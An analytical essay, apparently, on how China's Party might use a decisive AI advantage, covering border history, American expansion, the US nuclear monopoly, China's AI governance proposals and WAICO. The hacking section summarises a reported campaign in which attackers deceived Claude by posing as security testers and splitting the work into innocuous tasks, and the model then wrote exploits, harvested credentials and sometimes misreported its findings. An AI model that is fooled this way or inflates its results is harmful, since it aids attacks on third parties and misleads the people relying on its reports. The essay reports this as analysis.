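Ten independent examples of restraint towards strong countries would raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.76, but real examples would raise it less because they are seldom independent. If China avoided a war with the United States in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996 because it was weak, the same weakness probably explains why it avoided one in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter.

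The same rule of probability applies to the pessimists' case. If bullying makes it less likely that a state is peaceful by preference, then the absence of bullying must make it more likely, if only slightly. Pessimists are therefore mistaken if they treat China's threats as proof of ambition but dismiss its patience as cunning.

The most useful cases are therefore those where China was much stronger than the other country and no great power was likely to intervene. One good example is Mongolia, which has about 3.5 million people and sells most of its exports to China. When the Dalai Lama visited in November 2016, Beijing postponed talks on a large loan, and Chinese authorities charged new fees on goods crossing the border. Within weeks, Mongolia's foreign minister said his government would not let the Dalai Lama in again. China has also built villages on land claimed by both it and Bhutan,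 which has fewer than a million people.

China has also made generous border settlements, so an observer has to count both kinds of evidence. One compromise and one act of coercion would leave his estimate at about 0.43, close to where it began. The details are more informative than the total. As the forecast based on regime security would predict, China did not take any of Mongolia's land or replace its government, but it would not tolerate a visit by the Dalai Lama.

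### Generosity that came from insecurity

The border settlements look like the best evidence that China prefers peace, because several of them were with much weaker states. When the Soviet Union collapsed, China claimed more than 34,000 square kilometres of Central Asia, and the new governments there could not have fought for it. According to Fravel, China settled for about 22 per cent of the disputed land on its border with Kazakhstan and 32 per cent on its border with Kyrgyzstan. It compromised in eight disputes during the 1990s, while its power was growing quickly. By 1951, it had made all its claims to offshore islands, except the Senkaku Islands, and to places it considers part of the homeland, such as Taiwan.

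But Fravel attributes the compromises to unrest inside China, and the concessions China received in return support this explanation. Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China, closed newspapers and dissolved political parties. Kyrgyzstan's president promised that nobody would use his country's soil for activities against China. Fravel describes such behaviour as peaceful but says its source is "not necessarily benign".

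His explanation changes the calculation. The invented 0.3 chance that a merely weak state would compromise rested on the assumption that such a state had little to gain from giving way. If it needed its neighbour's police to help put down a rebellion, that chance might be 0.7. The same generous treaty would then raise the probability that the state's preferences are peaceful to only 0.56, instead of 0.75.

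Fravel says a government in a border dispute can compromise, use or threaten force, or maintain its claim and wait. Waiting is usually the most attractive choice, because force risks a war and concessions anger people at home. Insecurity made waiting less attractive to China, because it needed its neighbours' cooperation. AI that protected the Party from revolt would make waiting attractive again, and a decisive advantage would make force more attractive too, so the Party would have little reason to compromise.

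Fravel saw an early form of this problem in 2005, when he warned that as the Party's control of its frontier regions grew stronger, it would feel less insecure and so have less reason to compromise with India and Bhutan. In *Things Fall Apart* (2015), he added that China's good relations with its neighbours had begun to deteriorate as it asserted its claims at sea.

Settled borders might be safer than unsettled ones. Some of the treaties run to hundreds of pages and fix the boundary precisely, which makes it awkward to reopen. Fravel expected the treaties to last partly because China needed to work with the rest of East Asia, a need that overwhelming power would weaken. But much of the land China gave up is high mountain or desert, and a Party with a decisive AI advantage might see no point in getting it back. Fravel's findings give a reason to expect fewer concessions but do not show that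 the Party would make new claims.

### America before and after 1898

The American example is useful because historians know a great deal about what the country's leaders wanted before they had the means to get it. In *From Wealth to Power* (1998), Fareed Zakaria asks why the United States was still a minor power in 1885, when it was already the richest country in the world. He examined 54 occasions between 1865 and 1908 on which it could have expanded its influence abroad. According to FEE's 1999 review of the book, the country took six of 22 opportunities before 1889, including the purchase of Alaska, and 25 of 32 from 1889 on.

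Zakaria thinks America expanded overseas once its presidents could draw on the nation's wealth. The country did little abroad for decades after it became strong enough to do more, which doesn't fit the theory that nations expand whenever they can. Nor was it responding to a serious threat when it finally took an overseas empire, as the theory that nations expand only when threatened would predict. His explanation for the delay is that a rich nation can have a weak state. Secretary of State William Seward wanted territory in the 1860s, but the Senate fought the executive for control of foreign policy, and the federal government had few officials and a small navy.

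Several reviewers found Zakaria's theory too simple. Beisner, in *Strong State, Weaker Theory*, objects that the capacity to act is not a motive for acting. By Zakaria's logic, he says, Kennedy and Johnson went into Vietnam because they had enough troops and aircraft. FEE's reviewer points out that President James Polk was eager to expand in the 1840s with an even weaker government. Amr Sabet, in a review of *From Wealth to Power*, argues that economic growth also strengthened the American state, so the two causes are hard to separate. Alan Ryan, in *A theory of growing concerns*, calls the theory close to a tautology and notes that Zakaria himself admits it does not help explain the 1930s.

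These objections show that power does not automatically produce expansion. Still, some American leaders wanted territory long before they could get it. Ulysses Grant tried to annex the Dominican Republic in 1870, but the Senate stopped him. The United States also took about half of Mexico's territory in the 1840s and drove Native American peoples off their land throughout the century. Panickssery's imaginary European was wrong to look at the size of the American army and ignore how the country treated weaker peoples.

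China has recently put pressure on Taiwan and on rival claimants in the South China Sea, but there is no comparable record of Chinese leaders trying and failing to annex distant countries. This supports the restraint forecast. China has also had a strong central government throughout its economic rise, so on Zakaria's theory it should have begun to expand already. It has built a large navy and fortified reefs, but it has acquired nothing comparable to Hawaii or the Philippines.

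The comparison is less reassuring about what could stop the Party if it changed its mind. In America, the Senate blocked Grant, and a lack of ships held back others. No Chinese legislature can block Xi, and the Party already controls the country's wealth as fully as any government does. The only remaining check is the risk that other countries would fight back, and a decisive advantage would remove that risk.

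### China when it was strong

Some writers argue that Chinese culture would restrain a powerful China. An article from CKGSB, a business school in Beijing, says that China did not seek territory under the Song (960–1279) and the Ming (1368–1644), when it was most powerful. It attributes much of the country's present size to the Mongol and Manchu rulers of other dynasties. Hui's *East Asia’s Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* quotes several scholars with similar views and contrasts them with military historians who describe frequent wars.

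Wang (2011), in *Harmony and War*, tested the belief that Confucian culture restrains China's use of force. He studied the Song and Ming dynasties, when Confucian ideas should have had the most influence, and found that their rulers defended themselves when China was weak and tried to seize territory or destroy their enemies when it was strong. He likewise explains Beijing's recent policy of "peaceful development" as the choice of a country weaker than the United States.

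Wang gives strong evidence against the claim that Confucianism made China peaceful. Ian Sundstrom, reviewing Wang's *Harmony and War* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, writes that Confucian ideas sometimes encouraged war. In the late 1540s, Ming officials favoured attacking the Mongols, who were stronger, partly because they could not bear to see "barbarians" hold land that had once been Chinese. The belief in a peaceful past may come partly from China's histories, because the scholar-officials who compiled them systematically played down warfare, as Paul Jakov Smith writes in his own review of the book.

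Sundstrom is less convinced that power explains when China fought. The Yongle emperor invaded Vietnam in 1406 because a usurper's treachery there had enraged him. One Song emperor went to war to strengthen his support at home, and another wanted to prove himself an able leader. Each ruler was stronger than his enemy, but so were many emperors who stayed at peace. When the Ming grew weak in the sixteenth century, they still took more than 20 years to start accommodating the Mongols, and launched ten offensive campaigns in the meantime.

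The Ming treated two weaker neighbours very differently. They invaded Vietnam in 1406, made it a Chinese province and held it for 20 years, until a rebellion drove them out. In the 1590s they sent armies to help Korea against a Japanese invasion. Turchin notes, in a discussion of Kang's earlier work on Asian history, that the armies then went home and left Korea to its king. Kang's thesis of a long Asian peace covers only the major states that shared Confucian culture, and leaves out the steppe peoples, whom China fought often.

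The Manchu conquests are also hard to dismiss as un-Chinese, because the Party bases its claims to Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan partly on Qing rule, and it was the Qing who conquered Xinjiang in the 1750s. But how emperors acted centuries ago is a poor guide to how a Leninist party with nuclear weapons would act. The history mainly weakens the argument that something in Chinese civilisation would restrain the Party, and it doesn't show how far the Party would go.

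### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. It didn't use them to conquer the Soviet Union or anyone else, so optimists sometimes cite those four years as proof that a state can hold overwhelming power and leave its rivals alone.

The power was less overwhelming than it sounds. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the period, gives the size of the American stockpile:

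| Year | American nuclear warheads |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

From 1946 until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry atomic bombs, and they had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. In 1948 a team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year and ordered a simulated attack, no crew hit the target.

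The Soviet army had about 175 divisions. American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some said two. The planners did not expect atomic bombing to defeat the Soviet Union by itself. The United States would have had to raise huge armies and fight its way back onto the continent, much as it had against Germany.

The monopoly still seems to have brought the United States some benefits. Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan and backed down when Truman refused. Soviet troops left Iran in 1946 under international pressure, and Moscow dropped its demand for a role in controlling the Turkish Straits. Soviet leaders privately feared an atomic attack if war broke out. But the chapter finds little direct evidence that this fear shaped their decisions during the Berlin blockade of 1948, so it is hard to say how much of their caution was due to the bomb.

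America's nuclear monopoly gave it a long lead, but the Soviet Union could still punish it severely. An American government would probably have held back whether or not it wanted to conquer the Soviet Union. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence about what a state would do with a decisive advantage. The monopoly does show that a new weapon can look decisive years before a country has enough of it, or enough trained people, to win a war.

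Moral objections mattered too. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread among American planners, but its advocates often spoke cryptically because it offended the national ideal of never striking first. Truman's own reluctance went further. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein (2025) describes a White House meeting on 21 July 1948, a few weeks into the Berlin blockade, at which the defence secretary asked Truman to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. Truman replied that "this isn't a military weapon", because its purpose was to wipe out women, children and unarmed people, and that they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. He turned the request down two days later.

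That September Truman tacitly approved a policy paper that left the decision to use the bomb to the president alone. The restraint therefore depended heavily on who was president. In 1955 his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, told reporters that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. Eisenhower never used them, but he did not share Truman's sense that the bomb was fundamentally different from other weapons.

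Truman was horrified by what the bomb did to civilians, but an AI advantage might not provoke the same feeling. If the Party could disable another country's weapons through its computer networks, or win over its population with propaganda, it might take control with little bloodshed. A Chinese leader who would never order the destruction of Tokyo might be willing to take control of Japan in this way.

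### Whether the Party would want the same things

Even a correct account of the Party's present aims could be out of date by the time the Party held a decisive advantage. Mao armed foreign revolutionaries. Deng, who had fought in the same revolution as Mao, ended that support to win trade and investment. Xi has been much more assertive than Deng about China's claims.

Democracies also change course this way. Beisner's main examples against Zakaria are the shifts from Herbert Hoover to Franklin Roosevelt and from Jimmy Carter to Ronald Reagan, when American foreign policy became much more energetic although the country's power had barely changed. New information can also change what leaders want. Weiss says Beijing once treated limits on carbon emissions as a threat to growth but later saw environmental disasters as a greater threat to the country's stability.

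Changes like these make it risky to rely on either the Party's past restraint or its past aggression, but the past is still useful for some forecasts. Every Chinese leader since 1949 has wanted Taiwan and has refused to share power with an opposition party, so it is fairly safe to predict that the next leader will do the same. Forecasts about how China would treat Brazil or France are much less certain, because no Chinese leader has yet had the power to impose his will on either country.

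The advantage might also change the Party's aims. A government whose AI could design its technology and run its factories would have less need for the foreign money and markets that Deng sought, and officials who argued for keeping other countries friendly would have a weaker case. Leaders might come to see an independent foreign AI programme as intolerable once they could stop it, as the forecast based on survival allows. Power could instead make them more relaxed, because much of Xi's rhetoric is about foreign powers that want to contain China, and those powers would no longer be able to.

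If China gained a decisive advantage while Xi was still in charge, his speeches and decisions would be reasonable evidence of what he would do with it. If the advantage came in the 2040s, the leader might be someone who is now running a city or a province. Officials at that level say little in public about foreign policy, and those who hope for promotion repeat what Xi says. A successor could be as different from Xi as Deng was from Mao, and foreign governments would probably learn this only after he took office.

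If Xi used AI to make his position permanent, he might also try to bind his successors. Past successors could drop a policy because the officials who carried it out would obey a new leader. If Xi instructed AI systems to preserve his policies and nobody else had the authority to change those instructions, his aims could outlast him.

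## China's proposals for governing AI, set against its conduct abroad

Xi's government has published rules for how every country, including China, should behave with powerful AI. If the Party followed these rules after gaining a decisive advantage, it could not do much of what the pessimists fear. But the rules are declaratory policy, meaning a government's public statements about what it will or will not do, as distinct from its conduct.

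### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for Belt and Road countries. In the official text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), Beijing asks countries that supply AI to respect the buyers' sovereignty and obey their laws. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' internal affairs and "social systems".

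Beijing also wants all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It objects to "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, and to technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It says developers should keep AI under human control and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace, and that major powers should be "prudent and responsible" about military AI.

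China does not promise in the Initiative to renounce supremacy, though the clauses on monopolies and exclusive groups come closest. Beijing had gone further in December 2021, when it urged major countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" in a position paper on military AI for a UN arms-control conference. The Initiative repeats that paper's call for prudence but omits this phrase, which bears most directly on a decisive advantage. The omission may mean little, since the Initiative covers military AI in a single sentence.

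### From a proposal to an organisation

At a conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*. The government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference. Its 13 points cover topics such as infrastructure, data standards and safety, according to PPC Land's *China unveils global AI governance action plan framework*.

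A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, but not the United States. China had supported discussions within the UN framework about an institution to govern AI, but China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as outside the UN system. The UN does not seem to regard WAICO as a rival. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called it a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

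By November 2026 WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify the agreement. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the organisation was still preparing to operate fully. Members had already met in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join, though UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect AI and chip supply chains from China.

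Xi presented WAICO the day after the signing. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) described AI as a "trusted tool" that must always stay under human control, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. He said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against losing control of it. He also said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He announced no limit on what Chinese companies may build and did not offer to let foreigners inspect their work.

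Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Xi and Donald Trump agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, leaving the details for November. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. He did not explain how either government could check on the other.

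Beijing's version is vaguer. Xi asked the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

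### When a promise is evidence

Any government can praise peace, so a promise reveals its intentions only if making or keeping it would set back an aggressive government. The political scientist Andrew Kydd applies this idea to the end of the Cold War in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Under a 1987 treaty, Mikhail Gorbachev destroyed more than 1,800 Soviet missiles, over twice as many as the Americans gave up, and let American inspectors watch. In 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops. Both steps reduced the forces that a Soviet leader would have needed to attack Western Europe.

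A government can make a commitment more credible by binding itself in law, letting outsiders verify compliance, or giving something up at once. Legal force is probably the weakest of the three. China's promises to Hong Kong were in a registered treaty. Power points out in *Why Doesn't The US Implement Its Treaties?* that China has also ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but seems to ignore it in the South China Sea, while the United States never ratified it but behaves as if bound by it.

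The Initiative has no legal force. China's ambassador sent it to the UN secretary-general for his reference (United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023)). The Council of Europe's convention on AI, by contrast, requires each party to apply it to public authorities and to declare how it will deal with private companies. WAICO's founding agreement also binds the countries that ratify it, but Beijing's announced aims for the organisation are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. An aggressive government could agree to those aims without changing its plans. As host, China also gains influence over the organisation.

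The Initiative's main clauses would cost China very different amounts to keep:

| Clause | Cost to China at present | Whether outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Develop AI for good and put people and ethics first | Almost none | No, the terms are too vague |
| Equal rights to AI, with no exclusive groups or monopolies | Small, since it mainly restricts the United States | Yes, governments usually publish their export rules |
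| No manipulation of opinion or interference abroad | The loss of a tool that Chinese agencies use | Partly, when companies expose an operation |
| AI under human control | Perhaps slower progress, though the Party wants control anyway | Only with access to laboratories |
| Prudence about military AI | Possibly large, but nobody has defined prudence | No |
| AI knowledge and technology shared on open-source terms | Some trade secrets and control over who uses the models | Yes, anyone can download them |
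| An international institution to govern AI | Some freedom of action, if the institution had real powers | Yes, once it had rules |

China trails the United States in AI, so it benefits from any rule that stops the leader from shutting others out. It would propose such a rule whether it wanted only equality or hoped to overtake the United States and then dominate. The clause on equal rights is therefore weak evidence of which aim China has.

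China has changed its view of such rules before. In 1963 it condemned a treaty banning most nuclear tests as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. It tested its own bomb the following year. In 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only China and four other countries as nuclear-weapon states. Deng's wish for better relations with the rest of the world explains part of this change, but China also had less reason to object to restricting nuclear weapons to a few countries once it was one of them. A Party with a decisive AI advantage could similarly decide that only those it considered responsible should have dangerous AI.

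The new incident channel is a more promising test because an emergency would show whether Beijing would use it. The precedent is discouraging, since the Pentagon said China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

### Hacking with AI

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, among them technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It called this the first known large cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help. Anthropic described the method in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*:

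1. The hackers chose the targets and built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.
2. They told Claude that it worked for a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.
3. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Where it got in, it collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value.
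4. The hackers reviewed the results and approved the most important steps, such as whether to start using a weakness or take data out.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The attackers got into only a small number of targets. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work, and it presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its output.

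Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details needed to confirm the attack or identify the attackers. The company said it had high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the group, but outsiders have to take most of this on trust. China's foreign ministry replied that the government opposes hacking and fights it under the law. Beijing also accuses Washington of hacking, and in October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said that the American National Security Agency had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time.

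If Anthropic is right, the campaign is hard to reconcile with the Initiative, in which China opposes the theft of personal information and the use of AI to jeopardise other states' sovereignty. The campaign conflicts less with the clause on misuse, which mentions terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs but not governments. The hackers kept people in charge of the main decisions, but they fell short of the caution Beijing recommends to others by handing most of the operation to a model that they had deceived and that often gave them false results.

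But the campaign is weak evidence that China wants to dominate other countries. States with limited ambitions also spy, and a government that only wanted to protect itself would have good reason to steal technology from a stronger rival. If Anthropic correctly identified who the Chinese hackers worked for, the campaign does show that the Initiative's principles did not stop them from using AI against foreign governments.

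Another Chinese operation, Volt Typhoon, is more worrying, although there is no public evidence that it relied on AI. American agencies warned in February 2024 that its hackers had hidden in the networks of power, water and transport companies in order to disrupt them during a conflict. Beijing denies this as well. Access to a water system has little value for espionage, so the hackers were probably preparing to coerce the United States or slow its armed forces, perhaps in a war over Taiwan. But the Party might do this whether it wanted only Taiwan or dominance of the Pacific.

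### Influence operations

The Initiative's clause against manipulating opinion is one of its most specific, and there is fairly strong evidence that Chinese agencies break it. The Chinese law enforcement official who used ChatGPT as a diary for a campaign against exiles also asked it to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, shortly before she became Japan's prime minister. According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, ChatGPT refused, but the official later asked it to edit progress reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

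OpenAI had exposed a different method a year earlier. Accounts it linked to China used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles criticising the United States, and Latin American news sites published some of them, sometimes as sponsored content. In other operations, people used ChatGPT to write social media posts and comments on Taiwan and other subjects.

OpenAI found that most of these campaigns reached few real people. It knows less about who gave its users orders than about what they typed, so some operators may have been contractors acting with little supervision. The Takaichi case is stronger evidence of state direction because the user's reports described official work. Beijing routinely denies running such campaigns.

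Chinese officials ran these operations even though they brought the Party very little, so there is little reason to expect officials to keep the same promise when AI could persuade millions of people. The choice of targets is less alarming, because most of the campaigns were against exiles, Taiwan, or foreign politicians who had criticised China, and the Latin American articles were part of China's rivalry with the United States. Like the bounties on Hong Kong activists, this pattern fits the forecast based on regime security.

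### Selling surveillance

Chinese companies also sell other governments tools to watch their own people, which does not obviously violate the Initiative. A company that sells cameras to a dictator, at his request and under his laws, respects his country's sovereignty as Beijing uses the term. The Initiative also mentions democracy, freedom and privacy, but it contains no rule against selling to a government that violates them.

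*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three co-authors from the facial-recognition study, examines who buys this technology. It covers 1,636 deals in which companies supplied AI to foreign customers in 136 countries. An early version attributed 250 of the deals to China and 215 to the United States. In facial recognition alone, China led by 201 to 128.

Beraja and his co-authors tested whether some of China's lead simply reflects its size as an exporter, or its close relations with autocracies that buy many kinds of Chinese goods. They compared China's surveillance AI exports with its exports of other advanced technologies and with American AI exports. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, but not more likely to buy American AI or China's other advanced technologies. They were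 especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest.

The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but this does not prove that Chinese technology caused the decline. A ruler who has decided to crush his opponents may buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time, and he might have weakened the courts even without the cameras.

It is disputed whether China is pushing this technology or other governments are asking for it. The timing of the purchases suggests that local demand is important. In a 2020 Brookings paper, Sheena Chestnut Greitens counted at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese surveillance and policing systems, and emphasised local demand, including the wish to reduce crime. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and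 American companies to 32. About half of the advanced democracies he studied used such technology, so buying it does not show that a government wants to copy the Party.

Chinese suppliers have nevertheless made these systems easier to get. Ecuador built a national network of police cameras with Chinese equipment and a Chinese loan, and the country's domestic intelligence agency also received the video. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan security officials read the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. Huawei denied it, and the newspaper found no evidence that Beijing had ordered the help.

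Amnesty International reported in 2025 that Pakistan had first filtered its internet with equipment from the Canadian company Sandvine, then changed to a system from the Chinese company Geedge Networks. The newer system also used American and French components. Pakistan wanted to censor the internet before Geedge arrived, but with a Chinese supplier it did not depend on Canada's willingness to sell. Leaked documents show that Geedge also had customers in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar. Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia are all founding members of WAICO.

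On this evidence, Beijing has no objection to making autocrats more secure, and it sometimes helps them pay for what they buy. It does not seem to require buyers to adopt its political system, and its companies also sell to democracies. This fits better with Weiss's view that the Party wants a world where autocracies are safe than with a plan to make every country autocratic. The difference between those aims would matter less to people living under those autocrats, because a dominant China could make their governments much harder to remove without choosing who ran them.

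### Beijing's defence

Chinese officials argue that the United States is the country seeking supremacy. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022 and has persuaded allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to limit sales of the machines that make them. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it restricted China's remote access to certain advanced chips in data centres abroad. When Trump introduced his AI plan in July 2025, he called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

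This is a fair description of American policy, and it gives China a good reason to want the rules in the Initiative. But China could sincerely object to American supremacy and still want its own. At home the Party uses more competitive language. The proposals for its current five-year plan, which the Central Committee approved in October 2025, call for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. That is an economic goal rather than a plan for domination, but it suggests that Beijing wants more than an equal place.

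China's export rules have also become harder to reconcile with the Initiative. In 2020 the government put recommendation algorithms on its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths, a group of metals whose supply it dominates, with case-by-case review of sales for making advanced chips or for AI with military uses. It suspended the new rules the next month after a deal with Trump. The episode shows that China will use a near-monopoly to disrupt the AI supply chain, a practice the Initiative opposes, though Beijing was responding to American pressure and might not have acted unprovoked.

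Beijing's other argument is that China shares its AI. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others have released strong open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without the company's permission. This is more convincing than the speeches because it gives up control over who uses the models. A government that has downloaded one can keep using it even if it quarrels with Beijing. Researchers in poorer countries can also study and adapt models that they could not afford to train.

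Xi's promised training is much smaller. Five thousand places over five years is about seven a year for each member of the Group of 77, the main association of developing countries at the UN. The courses may be useful, but they would not enable any country to build its own advanced AI. They would probably also win China some customers.

Open models also suit companies that are behind. A Chinese company that gives away a model nearly as good as an American one can attract users and developers and make it harder for rivals to charge high prices. Competition between companies has driven most decisions to publish models, though Beijing encourages them. Some companies already hold back valuable models. Alibaba, for example, let people use its large Qwen3-Max model online but did not release it for download. The government has also reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the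 United States, partly for fear of them revealing secrets.

An open model from a company in second place is therefore weak evidence of what China would share if it were in first place. Publishing the best model in the world would be a much greater sacrifice, especially if the model could find software flaws or help to design weapons. Safety would also be a good reason to keep such a model private, so secrecy alone would not prove that Beijing wanted to dominate anyone. Beijing could keep the model private and still offer other countries supervised access, or let foreign inspectors examine how it used the model. A Party that wanted to preserve its advantage over those countries would have much more reason to refuse such measures than one that did not.

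## How Party dominance compares with American dominance

People usually forecast what the Party would do with a decisive advantage in order to argue that the United States should get one first. That argument also depends on what Washington would do with the same power, which few of them forecast. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is an exception. As Panickssery points out, it supposes that an AI lead would make Americans want to overthrow the Chinese government. In one of its endings, a drone-assisted coup brings down the Party, and elections follow.

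Forecasts of Chinese and American dominance should use the same method and assume the same amount of power. A writer who relies on past conduct, for example, has to count American wars as well as the Party's conduct in Xinjiang. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to "lock in a 12-24 month lead", which might still leave China able to retaliate, whereas people who fear Chinese dominance usually imagine a China that nobody could resist. A modest American lead will almost always look safer than total Chinese power, whatever the character of the two governments.

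The answer also depends on whose lives are being compared. About 17 per cent of the world's people live in China and 4 per cent in the United States. Nearly four-fifths live in neither country, and each government's treatment of foreigners would matter most to them.

### Checks on power

The main argument for preferring American dominance is that Americans can correct their government's mistakes. In April 2025, Tomás B. posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI. Erich Grunewald replied that American voters, courts, journalists and non-profit groups could improve the rules for AI, push a government project to act responsibly, or stop someone from using an early AGI to seize power. He also thought the world would be more likely to hear about reckless decisions in America than in China. He admitted that the Manhattan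 Project had stayed secret, but considered the Party's suppression of information about the origins of Covid a more relevant example.

Federalism adds to these checks, since American states run elections, have their own police and can sue the federal government. The checks still work at least some of the time. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Donald Trump had no authority to impose sweeping tariffs under an emergency-powers law, although he soon replaced some of them under another law.

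They have also failed badly. In 1942 the American government began to lock up about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, and two years later the Supreme Court upheld their exclusion from the West Coast. In 1988 the government apologised and agreed to pay each survivor $20,000. This came more than forty years late, but the Uyghurs have no comparable way to make the Party admit a mistake.

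### A fairly good future, or a much better one

OscarD (2025) makes a different case for American dominance in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He works on international AI governance, is not American, and wrote the essay partly to find out whether he favoured the United States only because he had more friends there. He judges the future mainly by the welfare of everyone in it, and accepts that anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake will think much worse of Party rule than he does.

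On welfare alone, he expects life under a dominant Party to be fairly good on average. Superintelligence might let central planners do as well as markets, or at least avoid another Great Leap Forward, and he tentatively thinks a secure Party would allow a little more personal freedom. He gives the persecution of minorities little weight because Uyghurs and Tibetans would be few in a future population of trillions, many of them perhaps digital. The Party might have forced these minorities to assimilate or excluded them from space settlement.

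This last step is hard to accept even if we grant his premises. A government that had erased one minority it distrusted would probably treat new groups the same way, and in a population of trillions those groups could be very large.

OscarD's main worry is that a future dominated by the Party would bring less moral progress. Over the past few centuries, people have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and he thinks most of these changes began in the West and spread from there. He expects more such changes where many people can argue for strange new ideas than where one or a few Party leaders decide everything. He blames the Party's system rather than Chinese values, because Taiwan has a similar culture but is far more liberal. He argues that if humanity spreads through space, the difference between a "pretty good" future and an excellent one could be astronomical.

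He adds that a Chinese lead would make AI itself more dangerous, because more of the people who study how to control superintelligence work in the West. China's lead would also probably be narrow, so both countries would be racing, whereas an American government a year ahead could pause for three months to work on safety and still be ahead.

In the comments on the essay, one reader asked for evidence that moral philosophy was stronger in the West, and OscarD conceded that this claim was "more vibes-based". Part of his evidence was that utilitarianism and effective altruism are more popular there, but he holds those views himself, so using them to measure moral progress is circular. Another reader, Joseph Chu, mentioned Mohism, an ancient Chinese school whose concern for the general good resembles utilitarianism.

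Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected that the West also has more believers in eternal divine punishment, a doctrine OscarD would presumably hate to see a superintelligence carry out. David Althaus answered with a survey he had helped run, in which 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme, unending punishment, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. The survey was online, and its organisers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 2,980 responses, many of them for carelessness, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence for either side.

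A commenter called titotal said that the essay treats the Party's present values as permanent, but that the Party's outlook has changed massively several times in a century. OscarD replied that a leader could use superintelligence to stop such changes.

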